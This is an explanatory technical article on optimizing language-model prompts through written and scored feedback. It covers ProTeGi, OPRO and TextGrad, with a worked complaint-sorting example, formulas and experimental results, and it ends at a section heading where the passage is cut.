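# Prompt optimization by language-model feedback: training without changing the weights

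## The parts of a prompt-optimization loop

Prompt optimization by language-model feedback adapts a language model to a task by changing its prompt, the text instructions that come before every input. One model attempts a batch of tasks, a program scores the attempts, and a second model reads the results and rewrites the prompt. The cycle then repeats. The first model's weights, the numbers its developer set during training, do not change, so any improvement comes from the wording of the prompt.

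### One round, worked through

Suppose a shop wants a model to sort customer complaints. Someone writes a seed prompt, the prompt the loop starts with: "Read the complaint and name its category: billing, delivery, product fault or other." A program runs this prompt on five complaints that staff have already labelled.

| Complaint | Staff's label | Model's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charged twice for one order | billing | billing | 1 |
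| Parcel came a week late | delivery | delivery | 1 |
| Kettle arrived with a cracked lid | delivery | product fault | 0 |
| Kettle stopped heating after two months | product fault | product fault | 1 |
| Parcel never came, refund still unpaid | billing | delivery | 0 |

The seed prompt scores three out of five. A second model then receives the prompt and the two failures, with a request to explain them. It criticizes the prompt for listing the categories without defining them. The prompt leaves out that the shop treats breakage in transit as a delivery matter and files mixed complaints by what the customer is asking for. The second model uses this critique to write a new prompt: "Name the team that must act. Choose delivery for goods already broken when the parcel was opened, and product fault for goods that failed in use. If the customer is asking for money owed, choose billing, whatever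 went wrong first."

The new prompt gets all five right, but this is weak evidence because the critique drew on two of them. The program therefore tries both prompts on twenty other complaints. The seed prompt sorts 13 correctly and the new one 16. The new prompt corrects five of the seed prompt's mistakes but makes two new ones, perhaps because the rule about money now applies to complaints that mention a refund only in passing. The program keeps the new prompt because it scored higher, and starts the next round from it. It would have discarded the new prompt if it had scored 12.

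Working systems make these requests in similarly plain language. In *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (2023), Pryzant, Iter and colleagues gave a model the current prompt with a group of errors and asked for several reasons why the prompt "could have gotten these examples wrong". In a further request, they supplied one of those reasons and asked for improved prompts.

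A rewrite can mistakenly change the task. One seed prompt asked the model to detect jailbreak attacks, messages that try to make an AI system break its own rules. The model missed a message that asked about child grooming techniques on the pretext of a school project. The critique attributed the error to the prompt's narrow focus on jailbreaks, and the rewritten prompt instead asked whether a message was related to grooming. The loop needs the second score to catch rewrites like this.

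### Names for the parts

The complaint example contains every part that the better-known loops share:

- The target model sorts the complaints. Its prompt improves while its weights stay fixed.
- The optimizer model reads the results and writes new prompts. It may be the same model as the target, working under different instructions. Those instructions are the meta-prompt.
- The task data are the complaints and their labels.
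- The metric turns an output into a number, here 1 for a match with the label and 0 otherwise. Where no label exists, a language model can do the scoring, and it then has the name of judge.
- Feedback text is any wording that comes with the score or in place of it, such as a critique or an error message.
- The proposal step produces candidate prompts, and the selection step decides which of them survive.
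- The stored prompt is the text that remains when the loop stops. The shop puts this into service.

An episode is one complete attempt at one task. A rollout is one run of the system on one task, together with its score, and researchers usually measure the resources a loop uses by counting rollouts. Each rollout leaves a trace, which is a text record of the run that includes any reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs. The trace for a complaint may be a single word, while an agent that books flights can leave pages. Many applications are compound systems, which are programs that make several model calls, each with its own prompt. In these systems, the optimizer must also identify which prompt caused a failure.

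Researchers divide the loop in slightly different ways. *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?* (2024) divides it into initialization, prompt updating and search strategy, and leaves the metric outside the framework. *Automatic Prompt Optimization via Heuristic Search* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats evaluation as a separate step and adds a stopping rule, which typically ends the loop after a fixed number of rounds or when the score levels off.

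### The objective and the update

Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers*, give a compact statement of what all these methods try to raise:

$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_X}\left[R(\pi_\theta(p), x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a task drawn from $P_X$, the whole range of tasks that the system will meet. The symbol $\pi_\theta(p)$ stands for the target model with weights $\theta$ running under prompt $p$, and $R$ is the score it earns on that task. So $J(p)$ is the expected score of a fixed model under a given prompt, and the loop looks for a prompt that makes it high. The same authors write the general update as

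$$p_{t+1} = \Pi\left[\,p_t \oplus \rho(p_t, \phi_t)\,\right]$$

In round $t$, the loop has a current prompt $p_t$ and feedback $\phi_t$, the traces and scores of recent attempts. The function $\rho$ uses that feedback to propose a change, $\oplus$ applies the change to the text, and $\Pi$ accepts or rejects the result. The formula requires no derivatives. In the complaint example, $\rho$ covers the critique and the proposed rewording, and $\Pi$ is the comparison of 16 with 13.

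Nobody can compute $J$ itself, because that would take every complaint the shop will ever receive. The loop works with an average over a sample:

$$\widehat{r}_{\mathrm{val}}(p) = \frac{1}{|D_{\mathrm{val}}|} \sum_{x \in D_{\mathrm{val}}} R(\pi_\theta(p), x)$$

The variance of this estimate is $\sigma^2/|D_{\mathrm{val}}|$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the score on a single task. If a prompt truly sorts 70% of complaints correctly, then $\sigma^2$ is 0.21, and the standard error is about 10 percentage points on twenty complaints and about 3 on two hundred. The shop's decision therefore rested on weak evidence. The two prompts differed on seven complaints, and the new one did better on five. If the prompts were equally good, the new one would still do better on at least five of the seven about 23% of the time. The problem gets worse with more candidates. A loop that compares fifty prompts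 on the same twenty complaints will tend to pick one that was lucky, and that prompt's validation score will overstate $J$.

### Training, validation and test sets

For this reason, careful experiments split the task data three ways. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual arrangement. It divided 100, 200 or 300 examples equally into a training set and a validation set. The optimizer model received the failures from the training set, and accuracy on the validation set determined which prompt was kept. After three rounds of rewriting, the chosen prompt was tested once on a separate test set.

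Earlier practice was looser. Pryzant and colleagues used 50 examples for development and 150 for testing, and they reported the best test score among the last surviving candidates. Read literally, this means they used the test set to choose the final prompt, which would inflate the reported score somewhat. They also plotted test scores after each step and found that scores on all four tasks peaked around the third. They attributed this to the loop either starting to overfit (fitting peculiarities of the training examples) or getting stuck at a prompt that small edits could not improve.

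A fall in accuracy on unseen tasks is not enough to show overfitting, though. Singh and colleagues ran GEPA, a later optimizer that rewrites prompts from traces, on simulated customer service for a telecom company, using the same tasks for training and validation. Accuracy on unseen tasks fell from 19.2% to 17.5%, which they attributed to overfitting. But GEPA reached only 15.8% when they gave it a separate validation set, and the spread between repeated runs was larger than the original fall. On a retail version of the benchmark, a separate validation set appeared to help. GEPA reached 46.7% with it and 39.2% without it.

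The same authors also tested whether a loop needs the acceptance step. They had a coding agent read a fixed collection of traces once and write a prompt, with no further rollouts and no validation. When every method had access only to the same pool of tasks, this single pass beat GEPA on three of four benchmarks. They then reran three of the benchmarks with a separate validation set for the search methods, and on each, one of these methods beat the single pass. The margins were five to seven points on test sets of 40 or 50 tasks, so the evidence that validation helps is only suggestive.

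### What persists from one episode to the next

The target model's weights don't change after an episode, and the next complaint arrives in a new conversation with no record of earlier ones. But the model sorts that complaint using a prompt whose wording came from earlier failures. It has no record of the cracked kettle, for example, but the prompt in every later episode includes the rule about goods broken on arrival. In this sense the loop trains the system, with changes to the stored prompt replacing the weight changes of ordinary training.

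Revising an answer within a conversation differs from prompt optimization because it leaves the original instruction unchanged. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, call this technique self-refinement. The model produces an answer, gets feedback from itself or another source, and then produces a better answer. In one of their examples, the model translates a Chinese passage on archaeology and then, on a second request, changes "a series of discoveries" to "a series of archaeological discoveries". The model may make the same slip on the next passage because it starts from the same instruction.

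Some methods sit between the two. Reflexion, from 2023, carries written lessons from a failed attempt into the next one, but Singh and colleagues point out that the next attempt is at the same task. Other systems, such as Dynamic Cheatsheet, keep revising a set of notes while they are in use. Their notes persist across tasks, but they have no separate training phase that ends with a stored prompt.

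Prompt optimization also has a near-namesake, prompt tuning, which leaves the weights alone as well. A language model converts each word or word fragment of its input into a vector, a list of numbers. Prompt tuning places some extra vectors in front of these. In the notation of Xiao and Zhu the input becomes

$$\mathbf{p}_0\,\mathbf{p}_1 \cdots \mathbf{p}_n\;\mathbf{e}_0\,\mathbf{e}_1 \cdots \mathbf{e}_m$$

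where the $\mathbf{e}$ vectors come from the actual text and the $\mathbf{p}$ vectors are free to vary. Training adjusts the $\mathbf{p}$ vectors by gradient descent: it computes how a small change in each number would alter the model's error, and moves the numbers accordingly. The resulting "soft prompt" need not correspond to any words. *Automatic Engineering of Long Prompts* (2023) lists the drawbacks: people cannot interpret soft prompts, the public interfaces of language models do not accept them, and the training takes more data than the tens or hundreds of examples that many applications have.

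A prompt in plain words avoids the first two drawbacks. These loops appeal to people in large part because many strong models are available only through an interface that hides the weights. Rollouts are also expensive, which is a reason to prefer a method that can learn something useful from a handful of failures over one such as GRPO. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that updates the weights by comparing the scores of several attempts at the same task.

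### Early history

The first widely cited system of this kind was Automatic Prompt Engineer. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) presented it as a search for the instruction with the highest expected score. A language model looked at a few input-output pairs and guessed what instruction could have produced them, and the program scored the guesses and kept the best. Across 24 short language tasks, the chosen instructions had a typical score of 0.81, against 0.75 for instructions written by people. The system had no critique step. Zhou and colleagues also tried generating and scoring variations on the best instructions over repeated rounds, but the top instruction tended to stay the same, and they left the repetition out of their default method.

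Pryzant and colleagues added the critique in 2023 with a system named ProTeGi. They called the written criticism a "gradient", by analogy with the signal that guides ordinary training, and the rewrite a step against it. ProTeGi also selected prompts more carefully, using beam search, which keeps several candidates (four in their experiments) so that one bad rewrite does not end the search. To save rollouts, it gave more trials to promising candidates, ranking each by its average score so far plus a bonus that shrank as that candidate received more trials. With an average of 25 trials per prompt, this rule led to a score of 0.83 on jailbreak detection, compared with 0.77 when every candidate received the same number of trials.

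ProTeGi improved on its seed prompts by 15.3% on average and on a search in the style of Automatic Prompt Engineer by 3.9%. The second comparison isolates the effect of the critiques, because that search doesn't use them. The benefit varied by task. Over twelve repetitions with a small budget, ProTeGi reached 81% accuracy on jailbreak detection, compared with 76% for the search without critiques. Its lead was only one or two points on hate speech, sarcasm and false political statements.

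## How OPRO proposes prompts from a scored list of earlier ones

In Optimization by PROmpting, or OPRO, an optimizer model reads a list of earlier prompts with their scores and proposes new ones meant to score higher. Unlike ProTeGi, it doesn't use a written critique. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presented it as a method for any problem where a program can score a proposed solution. OPRO depends on language models' ability to pick up patterns from examples in their input, in this case whatever the high-scoring prompts have in common.

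### One step of the loop

The meta-prompt has three parts:

- A list of the best 20 prompts so far, each with its accuracy on the training tasks. The list runs from the lowest score to the highest, so the best prompt comes last.
- Three tasks picked at random from the training set, with their correct answers and a marker showing where the new prompt will go.
- Instructions to write a prompt that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible.

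The program sends this meta-prompt to the optimizer model eight times at temperature 1.0. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At 0 the model always picks the most likely next word, while higher settings give more varied answers, so the eight requests usually produce different prompts. The target model then tries each new prompt on a fixed sample of training tasks at temperature 0. The program adds the new prompts and their scores to the list, keeps the best 20 and begins the next step.

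The loop ends when the optimizer model can no longer find a higher-scoring prompt or after a set number of steps, 200 by default in the prompt experiments. For school mathematics, the sample held about 260 problems, so a full run could take more than 400,000 rollouts.

OPRO never shows the optimizer model the target model's answers. The optimizer model may receive scores of 61 and 63 for two prompts, but no information about which problems the target model got wrong with either prompt, or why. Yang and colleagues tried replacing the random examples with problems that the target model had failed. The results were similar, and they concluded that the failed problems alone did not give the optimizer model enough information about the cause of the errors.

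### What a list of four prompts can and cannot show

Suppose the shop from the earlier example uses OPRO to improve its complaint sorter. After a few steps the list holds four prompts, all scored on the same twenty complaints.

| Prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| Sort this complaint. | 55 |
| Read the complaint and name its category. | 65 |
| Read the complaint carefully and name its category. | 70 |
| Read the complaint carefully, decide what the customer wants, and name its category. | 75 |

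The list doesn't show why some prompts scored higher than others. The scores rise with length, and the two best prompts contain the word "carefully", so a model might propose a longer prompt with more appeals to care. But the useful addition may have been "decide what the customer wants", because this shop files mixed complaints by what the customer is asking for.

The ranking could also be luck, because just four complaints separate the best prompt from the worst, and twenty complaints give only a rough estimate of a prompt's accuracy.

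The next step tests whatever the optimizer model proposes, so a wrong guess may waste only some rollouts. A lucky score does more lasting damage because the sample is fixed. Testing the same prompt again would not correct its score, and the prompt stays near the end of the list until better-scoring ones displace it.

### Lines and routes

Yang and colleagues first tried OPRO on two mathematical problems. In linear regression, the task was to find the slope $w$ and intercept $b$ of a line through 50 slightly noisy points. The meta-prompt listed pairs of $w$ and $b$ values with their errors but left out the formula, because a model that sees the formula can often calculate the answer directly. The search began with five random pairs, with both values between 10 and 20.

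When the true values lay in the starting range, text-bison (a Google model), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 needed about 4 to 13 steps on average. When the true slope was 36 and the true intercept was −1, they needed 36 to 50 steps. GPT-4 tried about 116 different slope-intercept pairs in that case, compared with 17 to 26 when the true values were in the starting range.

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of points. The next table gives the average percentage by which routes exceeded the shortest possible length, for five problems of each size. Farthest insertion is a simple hand-designed rule that builds a route by adding one point at a time.

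| Points | Farthest insertion | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | text-bison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 15 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 4.4 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 30.4 |
| 50 | 9.8 | 11.0 | 133.0 | 219.8 |

All three models solved every problem with 10 points. With 20 points, GPT-4 found the best route in two cases out of five, and the simple rule did better on average. With 50 points, no model found the best route, and text-bison's routes were more than three times as long as necessary.

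A further test shows how a pattern in the scores can mislead. The Rosenbrock function, a standard test for optimizers, took the form

$$f(x,y) = (20-x)^2 + (y-x^2)^2$$

The function's lowest value is 0, at $x=20$, $y=400$. The search again started with both numbers between 10 and 20. The function equals 44,125 at (15, 15), 8,200 at (10, 10) and only 400 at (0, 0), so smaller numbers appear to be better. The models often followed this pattern to near (0, 0) and got stuck. The route from there to the minimum runs along a narrow curved valley, and a step to either side makes the score worse.

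The models also made up function values and proposed pairs that were already on the list, sometimes while announcing a new one.

### Results on prompts

The main experiments used GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and Big-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult reasoning and language tasks. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are of historical interest. The GSM8K results below use PaLM 2-L, a Google model, as the target.

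| Source of the prompt | Prompt | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | (empty) | 34.0 |
| Starting prompt | "Let's solve the problem." | 60.8 |
| Earlier research | "Let's think step by step." | 71.8 |
| OPRO with GPT-4 | A sentence opening "Let's combine our numerical command and clear thinking" and promising a fast, correct answer | 74.5 |
| OPRO with PaLM 2-L | "Break this down." | 79.9 |
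| OPRO with instruction-tuned PaLM 2-L | "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." | 80.2 |

These gains were measured on a version of PaLM 2-L that had no training in following instructions, and the "prompt" was the opening of the model's answer. Gains were smaller on text-bison, which did have such training. Its best OPRO prompt scored 68.5%, compared with 64.4% for "Let's think step by step." Yang and colleagues also reported the prompt with the highest test accuracy for each pair of models, so they chose the winners partly by using the test set.

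On Big-Bench Hard, OPRO's prompts beat "Let's think step by step." by more than five points on 19 of the 23 tasks with PaLM 2-L and on 15 with text-bison. That phrase was sometimes a weak baseline. On a task about ambiguous pronouns, text-bison scored 6.0% with the phrase, 68.5% with no prompt, and 73.0% with OPRO's prompt.

Some of the winning prompts are odd. For questions about a table of penguins, the winner was "Here is my new text:", which looks like the optimizer model's preamble to a proposal. On a task about people swapping coloured balls, the winner stated who held which ball, then added "They are all happy with their new balls." It scored 16.5% on the test questions, against 61.5% for "Let's think step by step." It also trailed on the training questions, 32% to 58%, so the low test score came from the search never finding a prompt as good as "Let's think step by step", rather than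 from overfitting.

Small changes in wording also had large effects. On GSM8K, "Let's solve the problem together." scored 60.5%. "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step." combines that prompt with another that scored 71.8%, but it scored only 49.4%. Because prompts with similar meanings can score so differently, a model that looks for shared meaning in the high-scoring prompts will often guess wrong.

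### Which parts of the method mattered

To test whether the list helps, Yang and colleagues asked the optimizer model for 50 prompts at once, showing it only the starting prompt, its score and some examples. On GSM8K, none of the 50 beat the starting prompt. After about the same number of proposals, the full loop found "Let's do the math!", which had a test accuracy of 76.3%. So the optimizer model's general knowledge was not enough in this case, and the scores from earlier steps helped direct it.

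Other tests changed one part of the meta-prompt at a time. Performance fell when the list ran from best to worst or in random order, perhaps because models give more weight to text near the end of their input. It also fell when the list kept its order but left out the scores. Three example tasks were better than none, but ten were not clearly better than three. EvoPrompt, a method from the same year, has the optimizer model combine two earlier prompts without showing it any example tasks. When it started from generic prompts on GSM8K, its results got worse over time.

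At temperatures of 0 and 0.5, the optimizer model often repeated one prompt for tens of steps, while at 1.5 and 2.0 its prompts tended not to draw on the list. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Adaptive Acquisition in Bayesian Optimization* (2026) criticizes OPRO for having no means besides temperature of balancing new ideas against refinements of old ones, and links this to erratic search in numerical problems.

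OPRO's default setup had no separate validation set. Training accuracy on Big-Bench Hard was often 5 to 20 points above test accuracy. In two trials with a validation set, however, validation accuracy rose and fell with training accuracy.

### Smaller optimizer models

*Revisiting OPRO* (Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr, 2024) repeated the GSM8K experiment with the smaller open models of the time. Each model served as both optimizer and target, and the loop ran for 100 steps.

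| Model | "Let's think step by step" (%) | OPRO's prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 24.26 | 29.81 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.52 | 32.13 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 32.75 | 31.24 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 39.35 | 27.98 |
| Gemini-Pro | 71.29 | 76.92 |

OPRO's prompts did worse than the familiar phrase on three of the four smaller models. LLaMA-2-13B also failed at the regression problem, and its output was a request for help with gradient descent that was not working. Its accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 10% to 31% across four versions of the meta-prompt that people had worded differently.

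The authors attributed the poor results to the models' limited reasoning ability, but model size alone does not explain the results well. The smallest LLaMA model gained from OPRO and the largest lost the most, and both ended with the same irrelevant prompt, "The correlation is present". Each model served as both optimizer and target, so the main comparison cannot distinguish a poor optimizer from a target model that responds erratically to wording.

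In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as optimizers on eight tasks, including route planning and writing prompts for a fixed target model. Unlike OPRO, their loop showed the optimizer a few high-scoring earlier solutions instead of a ranked list. Models that solved a task well at the first attempt tended to achieve better final results, but how often a model improved on the best solution so far explained about twice as much of the variation in those results. Some smaller models beat stronger ones because they made small improvements more reliably. The frequency of improvement was measured in the same runs whose results it predicts, so part of the relationship is built in. But the researchers also mixed models within a run to change how steadily it refined solutions, and the results moved in the direction they expected.

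### Why words suit the method better than numbers

A model can fail at a numerical problem because it gets the problem's structure wrong or because it makes mistakes in carrying out a sound plan. Guo and Bereyhi (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers*, tried to distinguish these causes in two more recent models, o4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. In one task, the models divided a power budget among many radio channels to carry as much data as possible. A program checked whether each answer had the right length and kept to the budget, then compared it with the exact solution.

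Many wrong answers followed the right pattern. With 150 channels and a budget of 60, o4-mini allocated 60.45 in total and Gemini 60.01, so both answers were invalid, even though the individual amounts shown were within about 0.005 of the correct ones. On larger problems, the most common error was a list with the wrong number of entries. In single attempts, about half of o4-mini's answers were valid at 90 channels, and more than half of Gemini's were valid up to 170. With up to five attempts and messages explaining the errors, more than half of o4-mini's answers were valid up to 130 channels, and more than 90% of Gemini's were valid at 200.

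The difficulties went beyond execution. When the goal changed to data carried per unit of power, o4-mini found the best allocation in only about 3% of cases with 40 channels, though many of its answers were valid. An answer counted as optimal only if it was within 0.01% of the exact solution, so some of these failures may also have been small numerical errors.

Guo and Bereyhi's prompts stated the objective and hinted that balanced allocations work better. OPRO's numerical tests withheld this information, so the model had to infer the structure from scores and also calculate accurately. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization*, ran an OPRO-style loop on standard numerical functions and found that this remains hard for recent models. On their measure of relative improvement, GPT-5-mini fell from 0.896 with two variables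 to 0.516 with ten, where two classical algorithms stayed above 0.98. The language models stalled early even on a simple bowl-shaped function.

Prompts avoid much of this difficulty. Almost any text is a valid candidate, so a proposal need not be exact to be worth testing. The optimizer model also uses knowledge that the scores do not contain. For a Big-Bench Hard task on the order of adjectives, OPRO's winning prompt for PaLM 2-L gave the English rule: opinion, size, shape, age, color, origin, material, purpose. It scored 96.0% on the test questions, compared with 89.0% for no prompt.

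This advantage shrinks when a task depends on local conventions. General knowledge doesn't show that the shop treats a kettle broken in transit as a delivery problem. The model might infer the rule if one of the three examples contained such a complaint. Otherwise, OPRO would have to propose the right wording by chance before that wording could receive a higher score.

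## How TextGrad passes written criticism back through a system

OPRO gives its optimizer model scores but no explanation of what went wrong. TextGrad, a software framework from 2024, uses written criticism, as ProTeGi had done for single prompts, and extends it to systems with several model calls. To find which call caused a failure, TextGrad starts with a criticism of the final answer and has a model work backwards, criticizing each earlier piece of text that led to that answer. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues introduced the method in *TextGrad* (2024), and *Nature* published a version as *Optimizing generative AI by backpropagating language model feedback* (2025).

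TextGrad imitates backpropagation, the procedure that trains neural networks. Backpropagation starts from the error in a network's output and works back through the layers, calculating how a small change in each weight would change that error. TextGrad also works backward from the output, but it passes back written criticism instead of numbers.

### The graph and the backward pass

TextGrad treats a system as a graph of variables. A variable is usually a piece of text, such as a prompt, a question, a model's answer or code. Arrows connect each variable to whatever the system produced from it using a model call, a simulator or a program that runs tests. The user marks which variables may change and gives each one a short description of its role.

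One round has four steps:

1. The system runs on a task, and TextGrad records which variables produced which.
2. An evaluation of the output serves as the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. It can be a verdict in words from a judge, a report of failed tests or a comparison with the correct answer.
3. In the backward pass, a model writes a criticism of the output, then of the variables that produced it, and so on back to the prompts.
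4. The optimizer model receives each prompt with the criticisms collected for it and writes a new version.

In backpropagation, the gradient for a variable $v$ is a sum over all the later variables $w$ that depend directly on it:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v} = \sum_{w} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}\,\frac{\partial w}{\partial v}$$

TextGrad uses similar notation for a different operation:

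$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v} = \bigcup_{w} \nabla\!\left(v,\, w,\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}\right)$$

Here $\nabla$ stands for a request to a language model for ways to improve the variable $v$. The request contains $v$, the later text $w$ and the criticism that $w$ has already received. The symbol $\bigcup$ means that TextGrad collects the replies. The model that writes the criticisms has instructions not to propose a new version of $v$, because a separate update step does that.

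### A complaint sorter with two calls

Suppose the shop from the earlier examples now sorts long complaints in two calls. The first call summarizes the complaint and the second names a category from the summary. A customer writes three paragraphs about a birthday present, a kettle whose lid was cracked when she opened the parcel. The system answers "product fault", but the staff's label is "delivery". The backward pass might produce these criticisms, from the output back to the prompts:

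| Variable | Text | Criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Category | "Product fault" | "The answer should be delivery. The lid was already cracked when the customer opened the parcel." |
| Sorting prompt | "Name the category: billing, delivery, product fault or other." | "The prompt does not define the categories. Put goods that arrive broken under delivery." |
| Summary | "The customer's kettle has a cracked lid." | "The summary leaves out when the customer found the crack, which decides the category." |
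| Summary prompt | "Summarize the complaint in one sentence." | "The prompt does not say which details matter. Ask when the customer first noticed any damage." |

The optimizer model then rewrites both prompts. Changing only the sorting prompt would not be enough, because the second call cannot apply a rule about broken deliveries if the summary leaves out when the damage appeared. This round takes nine model calls: three to run and evaluate the system, four to write criticisms and two to rewrite the prompts.

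Real criticisms can be much vaguer. In an example from Yuksekgonul and colleagues, the target model had to count the vegetables in a list that included three yams. It counted the yams as one item and answered seven instead of nine. The criticism of its prompt included a suggestion to add "Clearly outline each step of your calculation process, stating each quantity and the sum." and a recommendation to check each step. Both are reasonable advice for any counting problem, but neither is specific to the mistake with the yams.

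### Where the analogy breaks down

Most parts of ordinary training have some counterpart in TextGrad, but three important ones do not.

| Ordinary training | TextGrad |
|---|---|
| Weights and intermediate values | Prompts and intermediate texts |
| Loss as a number | Evaluation, often in words |
| Derivative | Written criticism |
| Chain rule, which multiplies derivatives | A request that includes the criticism of the later text |
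| Sum of gradients over a batch of examples | Criticisms placed one after another |
| Subtraction of a multiple of the gradient | A rewrite by the optimizer model |
| Momentum, which carries over earlier gradients | Earlier versions of the text, shown to the optimizer model |
| Step size | None |
| Magnitude of the gradient | None |
| Lower loss after a small enough step | No guarantee |

The step size controls how far the weights move in response to a gradient, and an engineer can halve it if training is unstable. Written criticism can't be scaled this way. The optimizer model determines how much of the prompt changes, and it may rewrite the whole prompt because of one mistake.

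A numerical gradient also has a magnitude, which is usually close to zero for an example that the network already handles well. A language model asked for criticism tends to produce some even when the answer is good. Yuksekgonul and colleagues instructed theirs to give none when an answer was accurate, but in one of their examples, the target model correctly counted eight animals and the criticism still recommended a shorter answer to speed up the function that checks it. Numerical gradients that point in opposite directions also cancel when added, whereas contradictory criticisms both reach the optimizer model, which has to choose between them.

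Most importantly, a TextGrad update is not guaranteed to improve the prompt. For a smooth loss function with a nonzero gradient, a small enough step against the gradient lowers the loss on the examples used to calculate the gradient, but a rewritten prompt can do worse even on the example that led to the criticism. TextGrad's prompt experiments therefore tested every new prompt on a validation set, which ordinary gradient descent does not need to make an update.

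### Improving one answer or improving a prompt

TextGrad can treat either an answer or a prompt as the variable to improve. Improving an answer is a form of self-refinement and produces nothing that can be reused in later tasks.

Much of the attention to TextGrad came from its use to revise single answers, including code, answers to science questions, candidate drug molecules and radiotherapy plans. On 39 hard programming problems, GPT-4o solved 23% at the first attempt, 31% with Reflexion and 36% with TextGrad, averaged over five runs, so TextGrad's lead over Reflexion was about two problems. On 198 expert-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, accuracy rose from 51% to 55%. But TextGrad revised each answer three times and took a majority vote over all the versions, so the vote may account for some of the gain. OpenAI had also reported 53.6% for the same model without TextGrad.

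The criticisms can be wrong, so *TextualVerifier* (Situmorang, Krisnadhi and Wibisono, 2025) adds a step to check them. It splits a criticism into steps, has a model check each one and recombines the corrected steps. With Gemini 1.5 Pro on 412 science and machine-learning questions, this raised TextGrad's accuracy from 68.2% to 70.4%, a net gain of nine questions. Checking the revised answers instead lowered accuracy to 65.0%. All of these tests revised single answers, so they do not show whether checked criticisms would lead to better prompts.

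### Prompt results from 2024

For the prompt experiments, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used gpt-3.5-turbo as the target model and the stronger GPT-4o to write the criticisms. Each run had 12 rounds and used three training examples per round. A new prompt replaced the old one only if it scored higher on the validation set. The comparison method came from DSPy, another framework for language-model programs, and added as many as eight worked examples to the prompt.

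| Task | Seed prompt (%) | DSPy with examples (%) | TextGrad (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object counting | 77.8 | 84.9 | 91.9 |
| Word sorting | 76.7 | 79.8 | 79.8 |
| GSM8K mathematics | 72.9 | 81.1 | 81.1 |

These models are out of date, but the pattern is still informative. The gain on GSM8K is fairly reliable because the test set had 1,319 problems. The other two tasks had 100 test questions each, so the three-point gain on word sorting could be chance. For object counting, the final prompt had the model list every item with its quantity before adding, which addresses mistakes like the one with the yams.

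TextGrad also needed far fewer rollouts than OPRO. Each run's criticisms came from only 36 rollouts, and validation took about 3,600 more because the program tried each new prompt on 300 problems. The experiments did not test a version that rewrote prompts without criticism and chose among them using the same validation, so they cannot show how much the criticisms contributed.

### A direct test of the analogy

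*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether criticism behaves like a gradient. If it does, training on wrong answers should lower accuracy, because the criticisms would push the prompt in the wrong direction. Passing criticism back in stages should also matter.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did every job in the experiment: it attempted the tasks, wrote the criticisms and rewrote the prompts. The researchers used three sets of questions:

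- GPQA Diamond, the science questions that TextGrad had also used.
- Web of Lies, a set of logic puzzles about who is telling the truth. The model has to give the status of three people as yes, no or unknown.
- Multistep Arithmetic, which requires calculations with newly invented operators.

Each run made one pass through 30 training questions, in ten batches of three. The chained version used separate requests to criticize the answers, criticize the prompt and rewrite the prompt. A one-step version used the evaluated answers to write a new prompt directly. For the wrong-answer runs, the researchers replaced every correct answer in the training set with a false one, for example by adding a random number to the result of a calculation. In other runs they removed the answers.

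They ran each configuration 30 times without validation, accepting every new prompt. They also ran each one five times with validation, generating three candidates per round and keeping the best only if it improved on the current prompt. The table gives p-values for the runs without validation. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the change had no real effect.

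| Comparison with the normal chained version | GPQA Diamond | Multistep Arithmetic | Web of Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower accuracy with wrong answers | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Lower accuracy with no answers | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.00006 |
| Any difference with a one-step rewrite | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.004 |

Melcer and colleagues made several comparisons, so they required a p-value below 0.0125 in the first two rows and below 0.025 in the third. By this standard, wrong answers did not detectably hurt performance on any of the three sets, but removing the answers hurt it on Web of Lies. The one-step rewrite did about as well as the chained version on GPQA Diamond and clearly worse on Web of Lies. It may have done slightly better on Multistep Arithmetic, but the result just missed the threshold.

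According to the researchers, false answers were better than none because the loop mostly learns general instructions, such as to reason in steps, to keep answers short enough to finish, or to avoid giving up with "unknown". It rarely learns anything specific to one question. A false answer can still lead to such general advice. On Web of Lies, for example, a random label will seldom be "unknown" for all three people, so a model that gives up will still usually be marked wrong.

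Two further tests support this explanation. In the first, a request to improve the prompt's "output quality and accuracy", made without any training data, raised scores on GPQA Diamond and Multistep Arithmetic, though the chained version scored higher on Multistep Arithmetic and Web of Lies. In the second, the researchers trained the system for ten passes through the same 30 questions. Numerical gradient descent would normally begin to memorize such a small set, but training accuracy was about the same after ten passes as after one, and the system did not learn the false answers when trained on them repeatedly.

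The runs with validation are much less informative. Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a real effect of a given size. For a large effect of 0.8 standard deviations, the comparison between right and wrong answers had a power of 0.79 without validation but only 0.12 with it, so the comparison with validation would miss such an effect about seven times out of eight. The experiments cost about $42,500 in model calls, which helps explain why there were only five runs with validation per configuration.

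### How a false criticism raised accuracy
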